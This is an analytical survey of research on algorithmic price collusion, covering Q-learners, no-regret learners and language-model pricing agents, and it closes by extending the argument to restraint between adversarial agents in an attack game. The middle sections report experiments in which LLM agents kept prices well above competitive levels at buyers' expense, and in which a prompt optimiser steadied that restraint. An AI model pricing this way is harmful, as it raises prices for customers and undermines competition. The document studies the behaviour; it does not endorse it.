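Programs can miss a profitable price cut even when their exploration isn't random. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Hansen and colleagues on identical programs with no random element. Both programs try the same price at the same time, so neither ever observes what happens when only one undercuts.

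The obvious test is to make the programs explore more, but the results conflict. Bichler and colleagues cite a study in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. Calvano and colleagues found that Δ tended to be highest where exploration was extensive and new experience displaced old slowly. Programs also played best responses more often when they had explored more. The results may conflict partly because Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs eventually stopped exploring. If exploration never fades, the rival's behaviour stays noisy and there is less restraint to learn.

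### High prices against a no-regret learner

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices can be high even if neither seller makes threats and both do well by their own standards. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that its long-run average earnings will be at least what the best fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. The other chooses its prices to do well against that algorithm.

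Suppose prices run from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05, production is free, and a single buyer always chooses the cheaper seller. The optimiser charges 1 or 0.45 at random, each half the time, because if it always charged 1, the learner would charge 0.95 and win every sale. The learner could win every sale by charging 0.40, earning 0.40 per round. At 0.95 it wins only half the sales but earns 0.475 per round on average, so it learns to charge 0.95. The optimiser wins the other half at 0.45 and earns 0.225 per round on average. The buyer pays 0.70 on average, although competition would have pushed the price down to 0.10 or less.

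The optimiser isn't threatening the learner, because its prices don't depend on what the learner does. Synchronous updating wouldn't change the outcome, since this learner already calculates what every other price would have earned. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that the price stays above some fixed fraction of the monopoly price against any no-regret learner, as long as the optimiser earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. The fraction in the proof is small, but their numerical evidence suggests the true fraction is at least 74%. If both sellers use common no-regret methods, prices fall to the competitive level, at least where the cheaper seller wins every sale.

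Only the optimiser passes up a better one-shot action, so this is not quite mutual restraint. The learner's 0.95 is the best single price against the mix it faces. But both sellers earn more than they would by competing, at the buyer's expense. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases.

### Doubts about the forced price cut

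The best evidence for threats is the rival's response to a forced price cut, but Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off price wars. The programs could also settle on outcomes worse than the one-shot equilibrium and punish departures from them. Epivent and Lambin acknowledge that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium, but it is unlike how human cartels are usually thought to work.

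Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, showed that strategies other than reward-punishment schemes can produce the same pattern of price cut, response and recovery. They also studied a version of the market with only two prices, where it is possible to work out which pairs of strategies are collusive equilibria. A substantial share of the high prices did not come from such equilibria.

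The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* accepts that Q-learners can learn collusive equilibria, but only on time scales too long to matter to a firm's objective. With δ at 0.95, profits 100 periods away carry less than 1% of the weight of today's, while learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods. This objection is somewhat weaker if a period lasts only minutes, because a real firm's δ would then be much closer to 1. The paper also points out that the competitors use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, and suggests that firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange this.

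### An audit of 1,024 trained pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested several of these objections on the same set of programs. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for two million periods in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, then froze the policies by switching off learning and exploration. Their measure of restraint is similar to Δ but uses prices instead of profits. It equals 0 at the one-shot equilibrium price and 1 at the monopoly price. The pairs averaged 0.669, equivalent to a price of about 1.78.

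The results confirmed the original finding. After a forced one-period price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92%. On average, the deviator gained 0.035 in the first period and lost 0.208 afterwards.

The rival responded in much the same way when the researchers forced a price rise. When one seller raised its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its own from about 1.78 to about 1.51 in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Responding the same way to rises and cuts seems poorly suited to enforcing high prices, but it can still deter cuts because it makes them costly too.

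In each of 914 pairs, prices settled into a single pattern, either constant or a repeating cycle, whichever of the 225 possible situations they started from. Prices in such a pair will recover whatever disturbs them. Calvano and colleagues had reported nearly the same thing in 92% of their sessions, and took it to mean that the programs learn to restart cooperation after any disruption. Recovery alone doesn't show which interpretation is right, because whether it works as a deterrent depends on how costly the return is. Training does affect recovery. Prices returned to their earlier level in 99% of trials with trained pairs, taking about five periods, and in 70% of trials with random tables, taking about 14.

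The single resting pattern also weakens Calvano and colleagues' argument that a mechanical return to rest could hardly explain why both programs cut their prices further after a small initial cut. With frozen tables, prices need not return smoothly, because a small change in one price puts both programs in a new situation, for which their tables may contain very different prices.

The researchers also matched the programs with a scripted opponent that kept its price high until its rival undercut it, then retaliated forever. Of the 2,048 programs, 77% undercut it within four periods. This suggests they hadn't learned to avoid provoking retaliation in general, although none of them had trained against an opponent like this. The researchers could write both temporary and permanent retaliation into tables of the same size, so the table format was not the obstacle.

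The strongest evidence against the threat explanation is that the best possible deviation was profitable on average. Against a frozen partner, a seller faces a fixed problem with 225 situations, which the researchers could solve exactly. The best plan raised discounted profit by an average of 17.5%. Only 124 programs were already following their best plan, and both programs were doing so in only one pair.

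This seems to contradict the average loss of only 0.2% that Calvano and colleagues reported. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the two studies measured different things. As they understand it, the earlier calculation changed one choice on the usual path and then returned the program to its learned behaviour, which includes joining the price war. The audit let the deviator plan all its later moves as well.

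A one-period cut adds 0.035 to a profit of about 0.32, or roughly 11%, so a deviator would not usually gain 17.5% from cuts alone, even if its partner never responded to them. To gain that much, the deviator probably also steers its partner into rarely visited situations where the partner's table happens to contain an unusually high price, and then undercuts that price.

The gain was smaller when the programs trained for longer. The main population trained for a fixed time and restarted from a random situation every 10,000 periods. The researchers trained five more pairs without restarts until their policies were stable, following the original stopping rule. In these pairs the best plan gained 10.4%, and the one-period cut was unprofitable in all five. With so few pairs, it is hard to tell how much the gain would shrink with further training.

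The audit's supporting evidence includes a fall in the price index from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.23 with 200, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute to exploration being spread over more situations. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the programs with 200 prices may have learned very little. A table for 200 prices has eight million entries, and two million periods of training would leave most of them unchanged. If the audit used the original starting estimates, which are calculated for a rival that prices at random, the demand formula implies that a price of about 1.58 had the highest estimated value from the start. An index of 0.23 corresponds to almost exactly that price.

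The audit covers only table-based Q-learners in one market with δ at 0.95. Neural networks may behave differently. Frick found that, unlike Q-learners, they started to raise prices as soon as they could. But Frick tested them only with one-period price cuts, so it is unclear how much a better deviation plan would gain.

The evidence supports a limited version of the threat explanation for Q-learners. Their responses make a one-period price cut unprofitable, which may help to keep prices high, but don't deter a seller that can plan several moves ahead. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore call the collusion genuine when tested against a one-period cut but spurious when tested against the best deviation.

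### Restraint with a new partner

Calvano and colleagues also re-matched trained programs with partners from other sessions, leaving learning on but switching exploration off. Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%, then rose again quickly. The new pairs finished learning in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs had needed, but their final Δ was somewhat lower. Switching exploration back on restored Δ to its original level.

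If learning is also switched off, there is no recovery. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained Q-learners in a version of the market with 20 prices, then froze the programs and re-matched them. On average, the programs fell back to the one-shot equilibrium. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, meaning that each program had adapted too closely to its training partner. In the audit, re-matching reduced the price index from 0.669 to 0.134, equivalent to a fall in price from about 1.78 to about 1.53. If both sellers charged 1.53, Δ would be about 22%, close to the low point that Calvano and colleagues observed before their programs relearned.

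The collapse does not by itself rule out threats, because two programs that have each learned to punish any departure from their usual price will punish each other if those prices differ. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore also matched programs whose original pairs had settled on the same price, but the index was just as low, at 0.138. Two such programs might stay at that price if they started there. However, the audit averaged over all 225 starting situations, and from most of them the programs evidently didn't reach it. Returning to high prices depended on how both original partners responded.

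Eschenbaum and colleagues found that restraint could survive re-matching in some markets if each program's only input was its own last price. Such a program had less information about its training partner to overfit to. But once frozen, it can't punish a rival's price cut, because it has no data on the rival's price, so threats can't explain these high prices. The researchers warn that firms might coordinate on such a design and then train their programs separately. The resulting restraint would not be tacit, because it began with an agreement.

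### Restraint against a cleverer opponent

A frozen program that can't respond to price cuts is easy to exploit. In the example with prices of 0.5 and 2, if one seller always charges 2, a rival that always charges 0.5 earns 1.25 per round instead of 1, and the first seller earns nothing.

Coupled learners are harder to exploit because they continue to adjust. In the seven-round example, A earned 3.75 over the first six rounds but would have earned 6 by staying at the high price. The price cut reduced A's earnings even though B had no memory and no strategy for punishing it. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that coupling produces outcomes indistinguishable from those of a reward-punishment scheme in a market where sellers can't observe each other perfectly.

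An opponent that knows the learner's estimates can avoid most of this cost. Suppose the learner's estimate for the low price has settled at 0.625, its estimate for the high price is well above that, and it has stopped exploring. One price cut lowers the high-price estimate by a fifth, and three rounds at the high price rebuild it. The opponent can therefore undercut every fourth round without provoking a response. It earns about 1.06 per round on average, while the learner's average drops from 1 to 0.75.

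High prices against a no-regret learner require only an opponent that earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, which doesn't take a clever strategy. But these high prices can disappear if both sellers use common no-regret methods. The no-regret guarantee also limits how much any opponent can exploit the learner.

A fully genuine threat would also deter a clever opponent, provided it was patient. If no plan of deviation is profitable, a seller that works out its rival's strategy has no reason to cut its own price. The Q-learners in the audit don't meet this standard, since a seller that planned ahead could have gained between 10% and 18% on average. To find such a plan, however, the seller would have to know its rival's table or experiment at real prices, and a rival that was still learning might change its behaviour before the plan became profitable.

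## Restraint among language-model agents

The Q-learners learned restraint only by playing the game, which took them hundreds of thousands of periods. For an agent built on a large language model, developers train the model before the game begins, first to predict the next word in a huge collection of text and then to follow instructions. The text includes textbook accounts of competition and public documents about cartels, so before the agent has seen any prices, it can write that undercutting may start a price war.

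In the experiments below, the agent adapts because each new request contains a record of earlier periods and its notes on them. The model itself doesn't change during play. This adaptation is fast enough to matter to a real firm. If sellers change prices every five minutes, 300 periods take about 25 hours, whereas the Q-learners would need about eight years.

### Two copies of GPT-4

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. Two agents set prices for 300 periods. In each period, an agent sees:

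- its task, which is to maximise the seller's long-run profit
- the cost of a unit and a price it is advised not to exceed
- both sellers' prices, and its own sales and profit, for the last 100 periods
- the plans and insights it wrote down in the previous period.

It then explains its reasoning, updates its notes and sets a price. It isn't told the demand formula or that its rival is a program.

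The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, a profit prompt and a sales prompt, and ran each 21 times with GPT-4. The profit prompt repeats that profit comes first and includes the words "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The sales prompt encourages risky experiments and includes the words "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

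Both prompts led to prices above the one-shot equilibrium of 1.47. With the sales prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, and profits corresponded to a Δ of about 55%. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and combined profit came close to the monopoly level. When the two sellers used different prompts, both priced above 1.47, but the seller with the sales prompt charged less and earned more.

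The sales prompt seems to lower prices by changing what the agents write about. In their plans, agents wrote more about undercutting and exploring under the sales prompt, and more about keeping prices where they were under the profit prompt. The sales prompt also states that cheaper products sell more, but this information probably doesn't explain the lower prices, because agents with the profit prompt consistently confirmed it when asked.

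Fish and colleagues also told agents with the sales prompt that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. In theory, impatience weakens restraint, but the average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars. This is a weak test of the theory, because the agents weren't told how much better earlier profit is, and even a patient seller with δ at 0.99 prefers to be paid sooner.

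In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was 1.79, but the average Δ was only about 43%. Two sellers both charging a steady 1.79 would have a Δ of nearly 90%, so prices must have varied widely, either between runs or between the two sellers. GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4, still showed restraint, though less completely.

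In auctions, restraint depended on the wording of the prompt. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth v to each, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. In the one-shot equilibrium, both bid v and earn nothing. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below v and earned 0.115v per auction on average, compared with 0.006v for agents reminded that higher bids win more often. If both had bid almost nothing, each would have won half the time and earned about 0.5v per auction, so even the more restrained group captured less than a quarter of the possible gain.

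### Replacing an agent's plans

Some of the agents' plans warn against price wars, but a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choices. Fish and colleagues tested the connection with a method they call implantation. They rewound a finished run to an early period, between the 2nd and the 13th, and replaced the agent's notes with a single sentence, such as one beginning "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". The agent then set its price again, and the researchers compared the new price with the original.

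They did this with three such sentences, for both agents in each of the 12 periods of all 42 runs, which gave 3,024 comparisons. On average, the price rose by 0.039, about 9% of the distance between the one-shot equilibrium price and the monopoly price. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

The second result is an important check because deleting an agent's notes could change its price whatever replaced them. Deletion alone can't explain why one set of replacement sentences raised prices and the other lowered them, so what the sentences said must have mattered. Written concern about price wars therefore raises prices. It is less clear how much of the final price this concern explains, because the test measures the effect on a single price early in a run, and only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the original plans mention price wars.

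The warnings raised prices by 0.058 under the sales prompt but only 0.020 under the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues infer that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars. Those agents may also have had less room to raise their prices.

The actual retaliation looks mild. With the profit prompt, an agent lowered its price by about a tenth of its rival's latest cut, and roughly half of that response carried over into each following period. At that rate, a rival would respond to a cut from 1.78 to 1.58 by lowering its price about 0.02, whereas the Q-learners lowered theirs by 0.24. According to the demand formula, the deviator would gain about 0.03 and then lose about 0.02, so the cut would be profitable. This estimate comes from ordinary price movements, and agents may respond more strongly to a large, sudden cut. If it is roughly right, the agents are avoiding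 a price war that their rivals would probably not have started. Some Q-learners also fail to try a profitable deviation, but the language-model agents have a reason not to try it from the start.

### Sellers with different aims, data and software

Fish and colleagues mostly paired identical agents. Two copies of one model with the same instructions may easily settle on the same price and interpret each other's moves correctly, so restraint might disappear between sellers with different models or instructions.

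In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in the same market with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. They ran each pairing ten times.

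| Pairing | Price | Above one-shot equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | about 0% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Patient agent and a frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% |

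As the theory predicts, restraint weakened but didn't disappear when one seller was short-sighted or couldn't see its rival's prices. When the researchers repeated these pairings with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of about 1.93. The price fell to 2.00 when one agent was less patient and to 2.09 when one had less data, both still above the monopoly price. A plain instruction not to collude lowered prices much more, bringing them close to cost in most pairings.

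The last two rows of the table only weakly support Keppo and colleagues' conclusion that mixing types of algorithm prevents restraint. The Q-learners had trained with other Q-learners, and in the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a new partner of the same type was enough to lower prices to about 1.53, close to the 1.51 here. A thousand periods is also very little time for a Q-learner to adapt. Those two rows give the lower of the two sellers' final prices, which makes restraint look weaker still.

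The study also reports that restraint weakened as the number of sellers grew, with prices 11% above the competitive level for four sellers and 3% for five. Both figures use a competitive price of 1.47, which is the one-shot equilibrium for two sellers. The equilibrium is about 1.33 for four sellers and 1.31 for five, so prices were actually about 23% and 15% above the competitive level. However, groups of five never met the test for stable prices. Groups of three settled at 2.00, which is almost exactly the monopoly price for three sellers. Because 2.00 is also a round number, the agents may not have reached it by seeking the highest joint profit.

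### One model holds the price up, another profits

*Who Leads and Who Collects* tested mixtures of models from different companies in markets with four sellers. The sellers were run by the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning set as low as possible. The study ran each of 11 mixtures 20 times, for 200 periods per run. With four sellers, the one-shot equilibrium price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

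| Sellers | Profit gain Δ | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers charged the highest prices but showed no mutual restraint. Their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, and on average the sellers earned less than they would have by competing.

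Mixed markets with Gemini tended to settle at a higher price because prices started falling from a higher point. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run, above the other models' average opening prices. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude seldom changed theirs.

Gemini earned more than GPT when the two shared a market, but less than Claude or DeepSeek. In the markets it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. This small difference gave DeepSeek a Δ of 87% and Gemini only 59%. The gap lasted because Gemini rarely retaliated. Once prices had settled, it lowered its own price in response to only 22% of new undercuts.

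This still counts as mutual restraint, because DeepSeek could have gained more in the short run from a deeper cut, and both earned more than at the one-shot equilibrium. In this market, a seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the other three keep theirs unchanged raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Gemini's weak response would have done little to deter such a cut.

The evidence that particular mixtures raise or lower restraint is tentative. None of the effects for two-model markets remained statistically significant after correction for the number of mixtures tested. The market with one seller of each model showed significantly less restraint than the average single-model market in two tests, but only one of these results remained significant after the correction.

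Both studies find that using different models isn't enough to end restraint. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites work by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who found similar levels of collusion whether two sellers used models from the same company or from different ones. The two studies differ on who profits. In a typical run by Keppo and colleagues, the larger model led the move to a stable high price, then undercut the smaller one by settling at 1.75 against its 1.80. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Gemini led but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. Leading doesn't seem to consistently raise or lower a model's profit.

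The studies' results also differ on how hard restraint is for four sellers. Four DeepSeek-R1 agents took 542 periods on average to settle at 1.63, a price that would give a Δ of about 57%. Four Claude agents settled within 10 to 15 periods and did better. The choice of model may therefore matter more than an increase from two sellers to four.

### Competitive prices from language models

Language models don't always keep prices high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared different ways of connecting a model to a market in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller. In one version, the agent saw the full price history, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every period. Two such agents kept prices high enough that buyers received only 15% of the total gains from trade. In the other, the agent saw a summary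 of its own results and chose probabilities for different prices, which it revised only every 25 or 50 periods. With two of these agents, prices fell close to cost and buyers received 95%.

To find out which change mattered, the researchers altered one feature at a time in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Having the agents choose probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or summarising the history, roughly halved the distance between prices and the one-shot equilibrium. With all the changes together, prices were 13% of the way from the one-shot equilibrium to the monopoly level. There were only five runs per version, and they varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

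The agents' notes changed in the same way. When the agents had full histories and could see rival prices, they discussed the opponent in 96% to 99% of their notes, compared with 3% to 6% when they saw only summaries of their own results. An agent that can't see its rival's prices apparently has little reason to write about price wars, regardless of what the model learned in training.

But hiding prices from one seller doesn't guarantee competition. In a single run, Bichler and colleagues matched an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices with one that could. The agent that couldn't see prices learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because its rival kept returning to a high price. It earned 71% of the profit over the last 100 periods.

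### Prompts rewritten for profit

If a sentence in the prompt can move prices this much, a firm might use software to search for the most profitable wording. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents play in four markets for 30 periods each. Another language model then read the records and rewrote the agents' shared instructions. It was allowed to add general advice but not specific prices. This happened three times.

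Prices were already above the competitive level before the instructions were rewritten. The rewriting didn't significantly change the sellers' total profit, but each seller's profit moved closer to the monopoly level and prices became steadier. The agents behaved similarly in four new markets. By the last round, the instructions advised them to think about their price relative to the competitor's, to avoid matching it exactly and to avoid being the most expensive. An earlier version also told them to follow a competitor's prices upward while keeping a stable discount or premium.

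With so few markets, this is modest evidence that optimising a prompt makes restraint steadier, and no evidence that it makes restraint more profitable overall. The restraint also isn't tacit in the sense used here, because a model with access to both sellers' private sales and profits rewrote the instructions to raise their combined profit, much as a shared software supplier might. A better test would have two firms each optimise their own prompt from their own records, and they might well find that undercutting is profitable.

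### Drift, learning or convention

A habit from a model's training could affect prices in several ways. Prices might drift, changing without regard to profit. The agents might learn by adjusting to what has been profitable in the game. Or they might follow a shared convention, each holding its price because it expects the others to do the same, without having tested whether another price would earn more.

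The GPT sellers in *Who Leads and Who Collects* are the clearest case of drift. Their plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. Prices ended well above the monopoly price in most runs and below cost in two.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) argue in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* that language models learn restraint. In their market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price rises when total output falls. Language models held back production when they faced each other, but reached competitive outcomes against programs that always chose the best one-shot response. In markets with firms of different sizes, the smaller firms sometimes produced more than the one-shot equilibrium amount. A fixed habit of producing little wouldn't explain these differences.

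Some of Gemini's behaviour looks more like convention. In 4 of the 20 runs with four Gemini sellers, prices stayed at the opening level of 3.00. Each seller earned less than half what it would have earned at the one-shot equilibrium, yet the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Agents learning from profit should have tried a lower price. In the other runs, prices fell at first, so learning and convention probably both play a part, with market feedback lowering the price until the agents become reluctant to change it. No experiment has yet separated the two. Keppo and colleagues leave open whether their agents reason their way to restraint or retrieve it from training data, and Fish and colleagues don't know what in the training leads models to avoid price wars.

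In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) call cooperation spontaneous only if agents discover it during their interaction, which excludes cooperation that comes from prior knowledge or from training in human values. Restraint that language models bring from training is therefore not spontaneous in their sense, but it can still be tacit, because the rivals can hold back without exchanging a message or making an agreement. Two managers who learned about price wars from the same textbook can both avoid one in this way, and two language models with similar training are in much the same position.

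Shared training weakens the idea that each agent knows its rival only through its moves. If an agent knew that its rival was a copy of the same model, it could predict much of the rival's behaviour from its own. The agents in the experiments by Fish and colleagues didn't have this information. The researchers also kept everything the agents wrote out of the model's later training. Without that safeguard, a model provider could train on its customers' pricing records, and the next version might set one seller's prices using what it had learned from a competitor's private data. The sellers would still exchange no messages, but their restraint would no longer depend only on the moves they could see.

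## Whether the argument carries over from sellers to adversaries

Two sellers that stop undercutting each other both earn more. Two armies, or two programs that break into each other's networks, might also gain by leaving each other alone, and might learn to do so in the same way. The argument that they could has five premises:

1. Both sides do better if both hold back than if both fight.
2. The same opponents keep meeting.
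3. Each side sees what the other did.
4. The agents give enough weight to the future.
5. The agents learn restraint before one of them wins outright.

The market that Calvano and colleagues simulated meets the first four conditions, and the fifth poses no problem there because no price cut can drive a seller out of business. A real conflict may fail to meet one or more of the five.

### The attack game

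Suppose A and B each decide in every round whether to attack. An attack transfers g from the victim to the attacker, costs the attacker c, and destroys a further d of the victim's property. For example, a burglar might steal 4 from a safe, spend 1 on tools, and do 2 worth of damage to the door. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −(g + d), g − c |
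| **A attacks** | g − c, −(g + d) | −(c + d), −(c + d) |

With g = 4, c = 1 and d = 2, a lone attacker earns 3 and its victim loses 6, while each side loses 3 if both attack. Attacking raises a side's payoff by g − c, which is 3 here, whatever the other side does. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma whenever g is greater than c.

If B responds to an attack with permanent retaliation, A can compare two plans:

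- Hold back in every round: 0.
- Attack now and fight ever after: (g − c) − δ(c + d)/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good when (g − c)(1 − δ) ≤ δ(c + d), which means

δ ≥ (g − c)/(g + d) = (4 − 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.5.

More destructive attacks make restraint easier to sustain, because they make the resulting war worse without making the first attack more profitable. Raising d from 2 to 12 lowers the threshold to about 0.19. Restraint is hardest to sustain when theft takes few resources and destroys nothing. With c at 0.2 and d at 0, the threshold is 0.95.

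### Zero-sum contests

If attacks cost nothing and destroy nothing (c = d = 0), each one only moves g from one side to the other. The threshold becomes g/g = 1, which no agent that discounts the future can meet. Even a perfectly patient agent gains nothing from a truce, since mutual restraint and mutual attack both yield 0. The folk theorem gives the same result, because each side can secure 0 by always attacking and the two payoffs always add up to 0, so no outcome gives both sides more than 0. The same is true of any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess or two-player poker.

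Real fighting is rarely zero-sum, because it destroys things. But an agent learns from the reward its developers give it, which may leave out the destruction. If developers reward each agent for its own payoff minus its rival's, then with g = 4, c = 1 and d = 2, a lone attack is worth 3 − (−6) = 9 to the attacker and −9 to the victim, while mutual attack and mutual restraint are both worth 0. The agents are in a zero-sum game, although each principal loses 3 in every round of mutual attack. Training that counts only wins and losses has the same effect. Whether two agents can gain from restraint therefore depends on both the damage fighting does and how their principals define success.

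Agents in a zero-sum game may still fail to attack because they have explored too little. Suppose two programs have no memory, never explore, and learn at a rate of 0.2. Both start with an estimate of 1 for holding back and 0 for attacking. Each round, both hold back and receive 0, which lowers their estimate for holding back to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on. The estimate always stays above 0, so neither program ever attacks.

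Neither side earns more this way than it would by fighting, so this isn't mutual restraint in the sense used here, though it can look like a truce. It also breaks down easily. If A attacks once at random when both estimates for holding back are 0.64, A's estimate for attacking jumps to 0.8, while B's estimate for holding back drops to about −0.29, and soon both attack in every round.

### Meeting the same opponent again

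Retaliation deters an attacker only if the attacker will face the same victim again and gives weight to its payoff in that later round. Suppose an agent gives next round's payoff a weight of 0.95, but has a 50% chance after each round of never meeting this opponent again. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, just below the 0.5 that the attack game requires.

Two shops on the same street can easily keep track of each other. But an attacker on a computer network can come back under another identity, and a principal can replace its agent with a new version that has no history with the opponent.

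Conflicts are also more likely than markets to have a deadline, such as the end of a campaign or an election. If both sides know which round is the last, the backward reasoning from the repeated prisoner's dilemma implies that neither should show restraint in any round. The pricing programs that sold a limited stock over a fixed season still held back somewhat from undercutting each other, so a deadline may weaken restraint among learning agents without ending it.

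### Hidden and disputed attacks

In most pricing experiments, each seller sees the other's exact price. Restraint between language-model sellers weakened when one of them couldn't see the other's price. Attackers often have good reason to hide what they do, so poor information is probably a bigger obstacle to restraint in conflicts than in markets.

Let p be the chance that an attack leads to permanent war, and count the attacker's later payoffs as 0 if it doesn't. Attacking then yields (g − c) − pδ(c + d)/(1 − δ), so restraint requires

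δ ≥ (g − c) / (g − c + p(c + d)).

With g = 4, c = 1 and d = 2, this gives:

| Chance that an attack leads to war | Lowest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.91 |

Slow detection has a similar effect. If the victim needs ten rounds to work out who is attacking, the attacker earns 3 in each of them, and δ must be at least 0.93.

Mistaken blame can start a war between two sides that were both holding back. If one peaceful round in 20 produces a false alarm, permanent retaliation ends the truce after 20 rounds on average. Shorter retaliation would let the two sides recover, but it deters less. A single round of fighting reduces the attacker's payoff by 3δ, which is less than the 3 it gained by attacking. A third party could also stage an attack that looks like B's work to set A and B against each other. Ordinary pricing has no close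 equivalent, because a posted price identifies the shop that posted it.

### Strikes that end the contest

After a price cut, the rival can always cut its own price in the next period, but a successful attack may destroy the weapons or disable the software the victim would have used to retaliate. The formula for hidden attacks also covers this case if p is the chance that the victim can still fight. If a first strike disables the victim half the time, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If it always disables the victim, no amount of patience sustains restraint. Gains from victory and fear that the other side will strike first both strengthen the temptation to attack.

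Decisive strikes also leave less time for learning. Suppose both sides already prefer to hold back but choose at random in 10% of rounds, so that each attacks in 5% of all rounds. If an attack on a side that is holding back has a 1% chance of ending the contest, the contest lasts about 1,000 rounds on average. The pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Learning should be faster with two actions than with 15 prices, but random attacks are also much more common early in training.

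Developers can get around this by training their agents in simulation and restarting after every defeat. But the agents would then face an unfamiliar opponent in the real conflict, and in the pricing experiments restraint largely disappeared when frozen programs were paired with new partners.

### Unequal strength

Restraint between sellers persisted even when their costs differed greatly. Differences in military strength can matter more, because the stronger side may do better in a war than in peace.

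Suppose each of A's attacks takes 6 from B, destroys another 2 of B's resources and uses up 1 of A's own. Each of B's attacks takes only 2 from A, destroys nothing and uses up 1 of B's own. If both attack every round, A gains 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 per round and B loses 7. A truce would give both sides 0, so A has no reason to accept one.

A lopsided truce is still possible. If A attacks in two rounds out of three and B never attacks, A earns 3.33 per round on average and B loses 5.33. Both do better than in a war, so patient players can sustain this pattern in equilibrium. It meets the definition of mutual restraint, although it might reasonably be called tribute.

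### Q-learners that share a table

Bertrand and colleagues provide the strongest theoretical support for the claim that learners can stop fighting. They prove that two copies of a Q-learner with one shared table can move from constant fighting to Pavlov, the strategy that punishes an attack with a single round of mutual fighting.

The attack game is a prisoner's dilemma, so the result applies to it if attacks are destructive enough. The attacker must lose more in the round of punishment than it gained from the attack, which requires δ > (g − c)/(c + d). With g = 4, c = 1 and d = 2, the right-hand side is 1, so Pavlov can't deter attacks. If d is 5 instead, Pavlov deters them when δ is above 0.5.

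Take d = 5 and δ = 0.6, and suppose that the copies don't explore. Mutual attack now costs each side 6, so endless fighting is worth −6/(1 − 0.6) = −15. Learning then goes through three stages:

1. **Constant fighting.** Both copies attack in every round, and the estimate for attacking after a mutual attack falls towards −15. If the estimate for holding back in that situation started at −12, the copies eventually come to prefer holding back.
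2. **Alternation.** The copies now hold back after a mutual attack but still attack after a round of mutual restraint. Each return to fighting is costly, so the estimate for attacking after mutual restraint falls towards about −9.4.
3. **Restraint.** If the estimate for continuing to hold back started at −5, it is now the higher of the two. Both copies hold back from then on, and the estimate rises towards 0.

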